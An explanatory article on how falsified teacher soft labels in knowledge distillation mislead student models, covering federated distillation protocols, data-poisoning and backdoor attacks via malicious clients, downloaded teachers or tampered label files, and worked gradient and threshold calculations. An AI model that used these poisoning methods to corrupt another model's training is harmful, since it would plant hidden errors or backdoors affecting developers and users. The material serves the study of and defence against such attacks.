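# Corrupted soft labels in knowledge distillation: how a teacher's false confidence misleads a student, and what similar classes have to do with it

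## Soft labels, distillation and who can tamper with them

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The usual purpose is compression. The teacher is a large network, or an average of several, that costs too much to run for many users, and the student is a smaller network that should do nearly as well. The name and standard form of the method come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

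The student learns from the teacher's outputs without checking them. Anyone who can alter those outputs before the student trains on them can change what it learns, even if every training image and stored label stays correct. Most experiments on the problem use image classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

### From logits to soft labels

For each picture, a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between a picture's logits affect these probabilities.

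A classifier with four classes might give a photograph of a cat the logits cat 3.15, dog 1.90, deer 0.85 and ship 0. Their exponentials are about 23.3, 6.7, 2.3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, about 33.4, gives cat 0.70, dog 0.20, deer 0.07 and ship 0.03. These probabilities are an honest teacher's soft label (q). The hard label assigns 1 to cat and 0 to everything else. Both labels put cat first, but the soft label also spreads 0.30 of the probability over the wrong classes, most of it on dog. Students tend to learn better when they have these wrong-class probabilities.

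Hinton and colleagues add one more quantity, the temperature (T), by which they divide every logit before softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher values flatten the distribution, as the cat photograph shows:

| Temperature | cat | dog | deer | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| T = 2 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
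| T = 4 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Raising the temperature T keeps the classes in the same order but shrinks the ratios between their probabilities. Cat is 23 times as probable as ship at T = 1 and only 2.2 times as probable at T = 4.

Raising the temperature helps because a large network is often so confident that its wrong-class probabilities are close to zero. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 with a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Probabilities that small have almost no influence on training. At T = 20, a temperature they used in their experiments on handwritten digits, a ratio of a million to one shrinks to about two to one. The student trains at the same temperature used to produce the teacher's soft labels, then uses T = 1 after training.

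### The loss that the student minimises

Training a network means adjusting its weights in small steps so as to lower a number, the loss, that measures how wrong its outputs are. A student in distillation usually has a loss with two parts:

J = CE + β·KD

CE, the cross-entropy with the true label, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the true class. KD measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the soft label q. It is commonly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ·ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The distillation weight (β) sets how much KD counts relative to CE.

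Suppose a half-trained student assigns the cat photograph probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.30 for dog, 0.20 for deer and 0.10 for ship. Then CE is −ln 0.40, or 0.92, and KD against the uncorrupted soft label is 0.20. With β = 1.5, the total J is 1.22. The student can lower CE only by raising the probability of cat. To lower KD, it has to bring all four probabilities closer to the teacher's, including keeping dog well above ship.

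*Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form of the loss. Other papers, such as *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025), make the two weights add up to one. A weight of 0.6 on the teacher and 0.4 on the true label gives the same ratio as β = 1.5. When the temperature T is above 1, papers usually also multiply the KD part by T², because the training signal from soft labels weakens in proportion to 1/T². Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true label than on the soft one.

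That preference matters for security because the true label is the only part of J that does not depend on the teacher, and the larger β is, the less the label can correct a false q. Distillation also works on unlabelled pictures, in which case CE drops out and the teacher's output is the whole target.

### Federated distillation

Most of the research on falsified outputs concerns federated distillation, which has many teachers instead of one. It is a variant of federated learning, in which clients such as phones or hospitals train models together without handing over their data. In the standard version, each client sends its model weights to a server, which averages them. In federated distillation, clients send predictions instead, so they upload far less data. *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2018) used a small network for recognizing handwritten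 digits, with 1,199,648 weights. Instead of uploading all the weights at every exchange, each client uploaded 100 numbers. Clients can also use models of different designs, since the server doesn't combine their weights.

One round, as Tang and colleagues describe it, runs as follows:

1. Each client trains its own model on its private data with the loss J, taking the server's latest average as the soft label q.
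2. It uploads its model's predictions.
3. The server averages the predictions of all clients, each counting equally. (This step is the aggregation.)
4. The server sends the average back, and the clients train on it in the next round.

Every client is therefore a student of the average and, through its upload, one of the teachers behind it.

Averaging predictions in step 3 only makes sense if they concern the same thing, but the clients hold different private images. The main protocols handle this in different ways, and these differences determine what a false prediction can affect.

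A shared public dataset is the most direct solution. In *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019), all participants can access the same labelled public examples. Each participant first trains its model on these examples and then on its own data. In every round, the participants compute class scores for a random subset of the public examples (5,000 in the experiments), and the server averages the scores. Each participant then trains its model to approach this consensus, followed by a few passes over its private data. Training thus alternates between the two parts of the loss, first matching the consensus and then fitting the participant's own labels.

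FedDistill also relies on a public dataset, but an unlabelled one, and its student is a different model. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024) chose it as a simple representative of the whole family in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*. The server sends its model's weights to the clients, who train the model further on their private data and return only a probability vector for each public picture. The server then trains its model on the mean of these vectors. Since the public pictures have no labels, the server's loss has no CE part.

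The original federated distillation method of Jeong and colleagues, usually called FD, needs no public data. Each device averages its model's outputs over all its training pictures of each class, which gives one vector for "cat", one for "dog" and so on. It uploads these vectors, and the server computes each device's targets by averaging the vectors from all the other devices. When the device next trains on a picture of a cat, the soft label is the averaged cat vector. This takes little communication but is coarse, because a tabby that looks rather like a dog gets the same target as one that does not. A falsified cat vector also affects every cat picture on every other device.

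*FedCache* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) works at the level of single pictures, again without public data. Each client runs its pictures through a ready-made network that condenses each one into a short code, then uploads the codes with the labels. For every picture, the server finds the R pictures of the same class with the most similar codes (R was 16 in the main experiments). It also keeps a cache of the latest logits for every picture. When a client trains on a picture of a cat, the server averages the cached logits of the R related cats and returns the result, and the client minimises CE + β·KD with β = 1.5. A false entry in the cache affects only the pictures that have it among their R neighbours, and with R = 16 it makes up one sixteenth of the average for each of them.

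Papers in this literature use "logits" for both raw scores and softmax outputs. Jeong and colleagues use "logit vector" for the output after softmax, and Tang and colleagues also describe logits as softmax output. In FedMD, however, the participants send raw scores, and FedCache's formulas average raw scores too. Li and Wang remark that they could have sent softmax outputs instead and expected no large effect from the change. That is plausible when all participants are honest, but the choice matters when a client is malicious, because it can send arbitrarily large raw scores, while probabilities cannot exceed 1.

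If nine of ten clients send the honest prediction for the cat photograph as probabilities, the tenth can do no more for ship than claim 1.0. The average is then cat 0.63, dog 0.18, deer 0.06 and ship 0.13, so cat still leads by a wide margin. If the clients send logits instead, the tenth can enter 100 for ship and leave its other scores unchanged. The averaged logit for ship becomes 10, and softmax gives ship more than 99% of the probability. A server can clip extreme scores or convert them to probabilities before averaging, but plain averaging does neither. Roux and colleagues make the same point about ordinary federated learning, where a single malicious client can set the averaged weights to any values. They say FedDistill withstands attack better because probabilities are bounded and because false predictions change the server's model only indirectly, through its training.

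### Where outputs can be falsified

A malicious client needs the least access. It controls its own device and what it uploads, and the server cannot directly check how the client computed its scores. In Tang and colleagues' attack, the client trains normally on unaltered private data, then rearranges the scores just before uploading them. The client is one teacher among many, so its influence depends on the attacker fraction (α), the share of clients that are malicious. Some studies assume more capable attackers. Roux and colleagues assume that malicious clients see the honest clients' predictions before sending their own, can coordinate, and can each submit any probability vector, but they keep α below one half. Results under these assumptions describe a better-informed attacker than a lone client with a modified app.

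When the teacher is downloaded, the attacker acts much earlier, while the teacher is being trained. Developers often take a pre-trained model from a public repository and distil it themselves. Wang and Zhao consider an attacker who has complete control over how such a model is trained, publishes the weights, and does nothing more. This attacker does not know who will download the model, what kind of student they will train, or what temperature and data they will use, although the attack assumes data broadly similar to the attacker's own. The model itself is corrupt, so its outputs can mislead the student even though they are exactly what the model computes. The aim is usually a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model choose the attacker's class whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

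Controlling the teacher's weights is not always enough for that. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) built a teacher with a conventional backdoor that worked on 99.8% of pictures with the trigger. A student distilled from it on clean pictures responded to the trigger in only 0.2% of cases. The student had never seen the trigger, and the teacher's answers on clean pictures were evidently little affected by the backdoor. Wang and Zhao therefore fine-tune the teacher at a very low learning rate so that the backdoor also shifts its outputs on ordinary pictures, and they report that it then passes reliably to students of various designs. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) examines the same risk for language models that learn from a teacher's feedback during training. Its attacker also only publishes a teacher, although the trigger may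 appear in a very small part of the training data.

A prediction service is a model that customers can query but not download. Its operator can change the probabilities in any answer after the model has computed them, without knowing anything about the student. The known motive is defensive. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) describes a service that adjusts its probabilities so that nobody can use them to train a good copy of the model. Unlike a malicious client, the operator must still give paying customers correct answers. *Model-Guardian* (2025) does this by changing the sizes of the probabilities but keeping their order, assuming that ordinary users look only at the top class or the ranking.

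The last place where someone could tamper with soft labels is the file that stores them. Running a large teacher at every training step is slow, so *A Fast Knowledge Distillation Framework for Visual Recognition* (2021) runs it once over many random crops of each image, saves the soft labels, and has the student load them from disk. These files can be far bigger than the images themselves. *Hard Labels In!* (2025) reports nearly 30 GB of soft labels for less than 1 GB of images in one condensed version of ImageNet, a standard image collection. *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (2026) proposes that one company compute soft labels from its language model and send them, compressed, to another company that cannot run the model itself.

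To falsify such a file, an attacker must either supply it or be able to write to it. The attacker doesn't need access to the pictures, the teacher's weights or the student's training code. They can assign any soft label to every picture and take as long as they like, whereas a malicious client's contribution is averaged with those of honest clients. A trainer who also has the teacher can recompute a few entries and compare them with the file, but the second company in the arrangement above cannot. Jha and colleagues planted a working backdoor in a student by controlling only the soft labels of clean pictures, whereas distilling from a conventionally backdoored teacher had not produced one.

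## What the probabilities on wrong classes teach

Someone who falsifies the soft label of the cat photograph can leave cat at 0.70 and rearrange only the other 0.30. How much this harms the student depends partly on what it was gaining from those wrong-class probabilities. The usual explanation is that "cat 0.70, dog 0.20" helps a student more than "cat" alone because it also shows that this cat looks somewhat like a dog and very little like a ship. Later experiments support part of this explanation, but they also show that students can gain from soft labels that encode false similarities, and even from ones that encode no similarities.

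### The original evidence

Hinton and colleagues argued that the relative sizes of a network's wrong-class probabilities reveal how it generalises. In their example, a network very rarely mistakes a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it mistakes one for a carrot far less often. Resemblances also vary within a class, since one handwritten 2 looks a little like a 3 and another a little like a 7. A hard label gives only the correct class, so it omits these resemblances.

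Their first test used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits, and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74. The large network had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels in any direction. The smaller one was trained only on unshifted digits, so any benefit it got from the shifting came through the soft labels.

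In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training pictures, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. It got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mostly because its bias for that class (a constant the network adds to the class's logit) was far too low. After they raised the bias by 3.5, the value that worked best on the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s.

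Wrong-class probabilities can carry a great deal of information, but that information may not explain the drop from 146 errors to 74. The small network with 146 errors was trained without regularisation, so nothing discouraged it from fitting the training digits too closely. Any soft label discourages this to some degree, because a student whose target is 0.70 gains nothing by pushing its confidence towards 1.

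Label smoothing has the same effect and needs no teacher. It takes a small share of the probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With a share of 10% and four classes, the target for a cat becomes 0.925 for cat and 0.025 for each of the others. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) calls distillation an adaptive version of label smoothing, since the two are equivalent at T = 1 if the teacher gives every class the same probability. A third possible explanation is that soft labels mainly show the student which pictures are hard. Telling these explanations apart required an experiment that corrupted the information about which classes are similar and left the rest of the soft label unchanged.

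### Permuting the wrong classes

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each student had the same design and size as its teacher, so no compression was involved. The students learned from the teacher's outputs without the true labels and still made fewer errors than their teachers.

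Two further sets of students were then trained. For one set, the teacher's highest probability was kept in place and the others were shuffled at random among the remaining classes. The cat photograph might come out as cat 0.70, deer 0.20, ship 0.07 and dog 0.03. This keeps the teacher's confidence and the unevenness of the remaining probabilities, but removes the information that the cat resembles a dog. The other set trained on ordinary hard labels, with each picture weighted in proportion to the teacher's confidence in its top class. The table gives the test errors in per cent for four sizes of DenseNet, a type of image network. The last column is calculated from the others.

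| Network | Teacher | Student, intact soft labels | Student, permuted | Student, confidence weights only | Share of gain left after permuting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 | 32% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 | 26% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 | 40% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 | 61% |

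Furlanello and colleagues point out that the permuted students still beat their teachers in all four cases, so the gain cannot come only from information about particular wrong classes. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, cite the same experiment to argue nearly the opposite, that destroying this information removes most of distillation's benefit. That is true of three of the four networks. Confidence weights alone helped the two smallest networks, made no difference to the third and made the largest worse, so they explain the whole gain poorly.

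These shares are rough. When Furlanello and colleagues retrained the smallest student from a different random start, its error was 17.61 instead of 16.95, which halves its gain. The other three students' errors changed by at most 0.13 points. Across the four networks combined, permuting the probabilities preserved 38% of the gain measured against the first set of students and 45% measured against the second. This suggests that somewhat more than half of the benefit depended on assigning each probability to the right class.

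### Teachers trained with label smoothing

Permuting corrupts the soft labels after the teacher has produced them. Information about which classes are similar can also be lost while the teacher is being trained, because label smoothing pushes all its wrong-class probabilities towards the same value. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton saw the effect on students when they tried to repeat the MNIST experiment in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019). A teacher trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had an error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%.

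An error rate of 0.91% is still far better than the 1.46% of the small network that Hinton and colleagues trained on hard labels. If the two papers are comparable, about three quarters of the original gain remained. But the comparison is loose, and the two teachers differed in dropout as well as label smoothing.

Müller and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. They compared students whose targets placed the same total probability on wrong classes. Students of ordinary teachers, at temperatures from 1 to 16, all did better than students trained on smoothed labels with no teacher. Students of label-smoothed teachers did no better than those without a teacher, and sometimes worse. Since the total was the same, the difference must come from how the teacher divided it among classes and across pictures.

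Label smoothing had a matching effect inside the teacher. It gathered the training pictures of each class into a tight cluster about equally far from every other class, so the cats that looked like dogs no longer stood apart from the other cats. As training went on, the difference between two logits also carried less information about which training picture produced it. Late in training, the estimated amount had fallen to little more than the class label alone would give, and it fell more steeply with label smoothing.

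*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the conclusion. It reports that label-smoothed teachers do not impair their students and that the teacher's accuracy matters more. Its explanation is that smoothing moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier for the student to distinguish.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced the disagreement to the temperature, T. They distilled a 50-layer network into an 18-layer one on ImageNet. At T = 1, the student of the label-smoothed teacher reached 71.6% accuracy and the student of the ordinary teacher reached 71.5%. At T = 3, the label-smoothed teacher's student reached only 66.6%, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary teacher's student.

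In Chandrasegaran and colleagues' explanation, a label-smoothed teacher shown a standard poodle still gives noticeable probability to miniature poodle and almost none to unrelated classes. Raising the temperature brings the probability of miniature poodle closer to that of standard poodle, while the probabilities of unrelated classes stay negligible. The student therefore learns to represent the two breeds as more alike than they are. The researchers measured this for ten kinds of dog and snake by comparing each one's distance to four similar classes with its distance to 20 dissimilar ones. On the training pictures, all ten moved towards their similar classes as the temperature rose from 1 to 3.

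Of the two students they measured, the one that drifted more also lost more accuracy. On images held back from training, the 18-layer student drifted on average about three and a half times as far as a 50-layer student, and it lost 5.05 points of accuracy, compared with 1.21. This small sample suggests that a soft label can mislead by giving a similar class too much probability, even when it identifies the right similar class. The harm doesn't reliably begin at any particular temperature. With an ordinary teacher on a dataset of 200 bird species, raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 improved the 18-layer student's accuracy from 80.2% to 80.8%, and they note that some drift towards similar classes may even help in such cases.

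### Splitting the loss in two

Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, left the teacher's probabilities intact and took the loss apart instead. The KD term is exactly equal to a sum of two parts:

KD = KD_true + (1 − q_true)·KD_wrong

Here q_true is the teacher's probability for the true class. KD_true compares the teacher and student on only two numbers, the probability of the true class and the total probability of all the others. KD_wrong leaves out the true class, rescales each model's remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compares the teacher's with the student's.

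For the cat photograph, KD_true compares the teacher's 0.70 and 0.30 with the half-trained student's 0.40 and 0.60, which gives 0.184. Among the wrong classes, the teacher's shares are dog 0.67, deer 0.23 and ship 0.10, and the student's are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. This makes KD_wrong 0.057, but the factor of 0.30 in front reduces its contribution to 0.017. The two contributions add up to the 0.20 calculated earlier for the whole KD term. If the teacher gave cat 0.99, the factor in front of KD_wrong would be only 0.01.

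Zhao and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-100 with one part at a time, plus the usual loss on the true labels. When they used KD_wrong alone, they dropped the factor in front of it and gave it a weight of 1. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same student trained without a teacher.

| Teacher → student | Both parts | KD_true only | KD_wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|
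| ResNet32×4 → ResNet8×4 | +1.13 | −3.87 | +1.76 |
| ResNet32×4 → ShuffleNet-V1 | +3.79 | +0.02 | +4.41 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | +1.70 | −2.30 | +1.50 |
| WRN-40-2 → ShuffleNet-V1 | +4.42 | +0.12 | +4.62 |

On these four pairs, the wrong-class part provides essentially all the benefit. KD_true became useful when the training data were harder. Adding it to KD_wrong gained 0.64 points when 30% of the training labels were wrong, and 1.51 points for one student when the training pictures were heavily distorted. This fits the paper's explanation that KD_true conveys how difficult each picture is.

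The wrong-class part also worked slightly better on the half of the pictures where the teacher was most confident than on the other half (74.23% against 73.96%), although the standard loss gives those pictures the least weight. The design shows which part of the loss produces the gain. But because it keeps every wrong-class probability on its proper class, it doesn't test whether dividing the same probability incorrectly among those classes would also have produced some of the gain.

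### A teacher with no information

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) tested a control that kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's soft label with equal probability on every class, so the label carried no information from the teacher. Across more than 4,000 image, audio and text models, this control frequently gave the largest improvements in accuracy and loss. They conclude that distillation often acts as data-dependent regularisation, and that it passes on less of the teacher's knowledge than people assume.

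This is the strongest evidence against the usual account, but most of the experiments used a temperature of T = 1. At that temperature, a confident teacher's soft label is almost a hard label, so the class similarities it encodes have little influence on the student, whether or not they are true. Raising the temperature did not support the account either, since students then resembled their teachers less. When a student did clearly come to resemble its teacher, their agreement rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones, which is worrying for anyone who distils from a source they can't trust.

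### When softer outputs help

If resemblances between classes matter, softening a confident teacher's outputs should help most when some classes really are alike. Ullah and Khojasteh tested this as a side question in their work on altering a prediction service's outputs to prevent copying. Before making any of those alterations, they raised the temperature of the teacher's outputs and trained students on them without true labels.

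At T = 4, the CIFAR-100 student gained 4.7 points of accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 student lost 1.0. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the student gained 1.6 points. Higher temperatures made the CIFAR-10 result steadily worse, and at T = 12 the student lost 6.5 points. Too little softening doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the student still lost 5.2 points at T = 10, where the teacher's median top probability was 0.42, the same as for CIFAR-100 at T = 4.

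Ullah and Khojasteh attribute the difference to how much usable class structure each teacher can reveal. The gains follow the median total probability that the unsoftened teachers placed on the wrong classes, which was about 0.006 for CIFAR-100, 0.0004 for Tiny-ImageNet and less than one in a million for CIFAR-10. If the gains depended only on the number of classes, they would be largest for Tiny-ImageNet.

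The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets with three different teachers. The total probability on wrong classes measures how unsure a teacher is, not how well it ranks them. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) found that larger teachers gave less varied wrong-class probabilities than small ones on sample pictures, although the highest probabilities fell on nearly the same classes. A permuted version of the T = 4 run would have tested the explanation directly.

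### Outputs that stand for no class

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues trained a student without showing it the teacher's outputs for any digit. They gave a small digit classifier ten logits for the digits and three spare ones that stood for no digit. The teacher learned to classify MNIST with the ten digit logits. The student then learned to match only the teacher's three spare logits, on images of random noise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts that the student went on to classify more than half of the MNIST test digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

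Similarity between classes cannot explain this result, which requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial weights. A training step that brings the student's spare logits closer to the teacher's then also tends to move the rest of the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved while learning digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* measured this alignment during training and found it weak but persistent. When *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* trained only the student's biases, accuracy stayed close to 10%. Scientific American reports that the wider study, which also covered language models, found the effect only between very similar networks, such as versions of one base model.

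Most distillation does not meet that condition, because the student is smaller than the teacher or has a different design. FedDistill could come close, since every client starts from the weights the server sends out. The digit experiment doesn't show whether a malicious client could exploit this, which is a separate question from whether it can falsify resemblances.

### How much a falsifier can destroy

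The permutation test gives the most direct estimate of how much true resemblances between classes help a student. In Furlanello and colleagues' four networks, losing them raised the error by 0.34 to 0.89 percentage points. The loss could be larger when a small student learns from a stronger teacher. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with such students, the wrong-class part improved the result by 1.5 to 4.6 points, though some of that gain would probably also survive permutation. On CIFAR-10, where softer outputs only hurt the student, there may be little to lose. An attacker who only scrambles the probabilities on wrong classes can therefore expect to raise an image classifier's error by a few points at most, and often by less than one.

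Someone who deliberately falsifies soft labels can make the errors consistent instead of random. Random permutations differ from picture to picture, so over many cats they average out to a roughly even spread, much like label smoothing. If every cat instead comes with 0.20 on ship, the student can learn that error. It can then lose more than the benefit that honest soft labels would have brought. Ullah and Khojasteh's deliberately altered outputs always kept the teacher's top class in first place, yet a CIFAR-10 student trained on them, with no true labels to correct it, scored 29.7 points below one trained on the teacher's hard labels alone.

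## How a false soft label changes the student's training

A false soft label affects every training step that includes its picture. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss J, which is the rate at which J would rise as each of the student's logits rose. The program then adjusts the weights to move the logits in the direction that lowers J. Most of the harm a false label can do follows from the gradient's simple form.

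### The push on each logit

Let p be the student's probabilities at temperature T, and zᵢ its logit for class i. The only part of KD that depends on the student is −Σ qⱼ·ln pⱼ, and ln pⱼ equals zⱼ/T − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ/T). Raising zᵢ therefore raises ln pᵢ at the rate 1/T. Through the sum over k, it also lowers the log-probability of every class, including i, at the rate pᵢ/T. Weighting these changes by the soft label gives

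∂KD/∂zᵢ = −(qᵢ − pᵢ·Σⱼ qⱼ)/T = (pᵢ − qᵢ)/T

because the probabilities in q add up to one. Hinton and colleagues state this result, and *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) derives it from the derivatives of softmax. The gradient of CE has the same form, pᵢ − yᵢ, where y is the true label written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Each training step thus raises the logit of every class whose student probability is below the target and lowers the logit of every class whose probability is above it. Suppose a malicious source gives the cat photograph the soft label cat 0.03, dog 0.70, deer 0.20 and ship 0.07, which it can make by moving dog, deer and ship up one place each in the ranking and cat to the bottom. The table shows the resulting pushes on the logits of the half-trained student from earlier, at T = 1. A push is the negative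 gradient, so a positive number raises the logit.

| | cat | dog | deer | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Push from the true label | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Push from the honest soft label | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Push from the false soft label | −0.37 | +0.40 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Total with the honest label, β = 1 | +0.90 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
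| Total with the false label, β = 1 | +0.23 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The honest soft label and the true label both push cat up and every other class down. The false soft label cancels more than half of the true label's push on cat and changes the push on dog from negative to positive. It doesn't push deer, because the student already gives deer the same 0.20 that the label does. The pushes in each row add up to zero, so a source can't raise one class without lowering others.

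Hinton and colleagues note that soft labels carry more information per picture than hard ones and that their gradients vary less from picture to picture, which lets a student learn from fewer examples and at a higher learning rate. This argument doesn't depend on the soft labels being correct, so a student should learn just as efficiently from soft labels that contain the same mistake for every cat.

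### Where training settles

At T = 1 the two parts of the gradient add up to (pᵢ − yᵢ) + β(pᵢ − qᵢ). This is zero for every class when

pᵢ = (yᵢ + βqᵢ)/(1 + β)

The student's best fit is therefore a weighted average of the true label and the soft label. For the cat photograph, this average is as follows.

| Distillation weight β | Cat, honest soft label | Cat, false soft label | Dog, false soft label |
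|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.515 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.418 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The student's answer changes from cat to dog once β exceeds 1/(0.70 − 0.03), or about 1.49. FedCache's weight of 1.5 is just above that. Without a true label, the best fit is the false soft label.

The soft label's push on the student also depends on the temperature T. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (2021) multiplies the KD term of the two-part loss by T², so the push on logit i becomes T·(qᵢ − pᵢ). When the soft label is uncorrupted, this factor keeps the push about the same size as the temperature changes. The label pushes the half-trained student's cat logit up by 0.30 at T = 1 and by 0.305 at T = 4.

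That balance depends on the source softening its outputs as agreed. If the source supplies finished probabilities, it can leave the false label unsoftened, at 0.03 for cat and 0.70 for dog, while the student trains at T = 4. The false label's pushes are then −1.03 on cat and +1.73 on dog, far larger than the true label's +0.60 and −0.30.

The point at which the answer flips follows from the same gradients. At the best fit, the gradients for cat and dog are both zero. Subtracting one from the other shows that the student ranks dog above cat exactly when

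βT·(q_dog − q_cat) > 1

At T = 1, a soft label made of probabilities cannot overturn a true label if β is 1 or less, because q_dog − q_cat cannot exceed 1. At T = 4, this is guaranteed only if β is 0.25 or less. The false label then flips the answer at a β of about 1.26 if the source softens it properly, and at about 0.37 if it doesn't.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures weakened the transfer of errors. They trained a small language model on a larger one's outputs and measured how much more often it repeated the teacher's wrong predictions than undistilled or uniformly taught models did. The largest increase fell from 6.32 percentage points at T = 1 to 3.80 at T = 2 and 2.20 at T = 4. These teachers softened their outputs normally. The paper's text mentions a T² factor, but the printed loss doesn't include one. Leaving it out would by itself weaken the soft label's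 effect at high temperatures.

A student may not reach the best fit, because it uses the same weights for all pictures and can't choose its probabilities for each one separately. Hinton and colleagues note that a small student typically can't match its soft labels exactly, and that it helps if the student errs towards the correct answer.

Limited capacity may also protect a student somewhat from a bad teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the width of a student language model from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, with nine tenths of the loss weight on matching the teacher. The widest student's gain in agreement with the teacher was about 2.4 times the narrowest student's on the teacher's correct predictions, and more than five times the narrowest student's on its wrong ones.

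### An error planted in a language model

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested whether one specific error passes from teacher to student. They used Nano-GPT, a small language model that predicts the next character, and TinyShakespeare, a collection of Shakespeare's writing. They trained the teacher on a copy of the text with every "the" changed to "tha". They then trained students on the unaltered text and this teacher's soft labels, with T = 1 and three different weights on the teacher.

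The researchers counted how often each model continued "th" as "tha" and as "the". The table gives "tha" as a percentage of the two combined, calculated from the paper's average counts over ten students for each of three teachers.

| Model | First teacher | Second teacher | Third teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the teacher | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| Student, teacher weight 0.1 (β ≈ 0.11) | 14% | 14% | 15% |
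| Student, teacher weight 0.5 (β = 1) | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| Student, teacher weight 0.9 (β = 9) | 56% | 61% | 63% |
| The teacher itself | 61% | 66% | 66% |

At the lowest weight the students picked up almost none of their teachers' error, and at the highest they nearly matched it. The softness of the labels doesn't explain this on its own. When the researchers replaced the teacher with equal probabilities for every character, weighted at 0.9, the figure was 13% in all three cases.

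A weighted average of the clean model and the first teacher would give about 18%, 38% and 57% at the three weights. The students fell well below these figures at the two lower weights and almost matched the figure at the highest. The shortfall makes sense if only a model's top choice counts, because a small shift in probability then changes the answer only where two characters already had similar probabilities.

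The error would have been easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy test, because the first teacher predicted 56.2% of characters correctly on unaltered test text, compared with 57.4% for similar models trained on clean text.

According to the paper, "tha" never occurs naturally in the text. This can only be true of "tha" as a whole word, since "that" and "than" contain it. Models trained without the teacher also produced "tha" about 106 to 112 times, so the planted error was already a plausible continuation, much as dog is a plausible mistake for cat. Giving the teacher more weight passed on more of the error, but the experiment had no comparison such as "thx", so it can't show whether plausible errors pass to the student more easily than absurd ones. The corruption came from the teacher's training text, so the student learned from outputs the teacher had actually computed.

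### When similarity matters

If the false soft label swaps dog and ship, giving ship 0.70 and dog 0.07, the first updates differ because the half-trained student gives ship less probability than dog. But the best fit is the same with dog and ship swapped, and ship overtakes cat at the same β of 1.49. The loss does not depend on which classes resemble each other, so similarity does not affect the result when the student trains on a single label until it fits.

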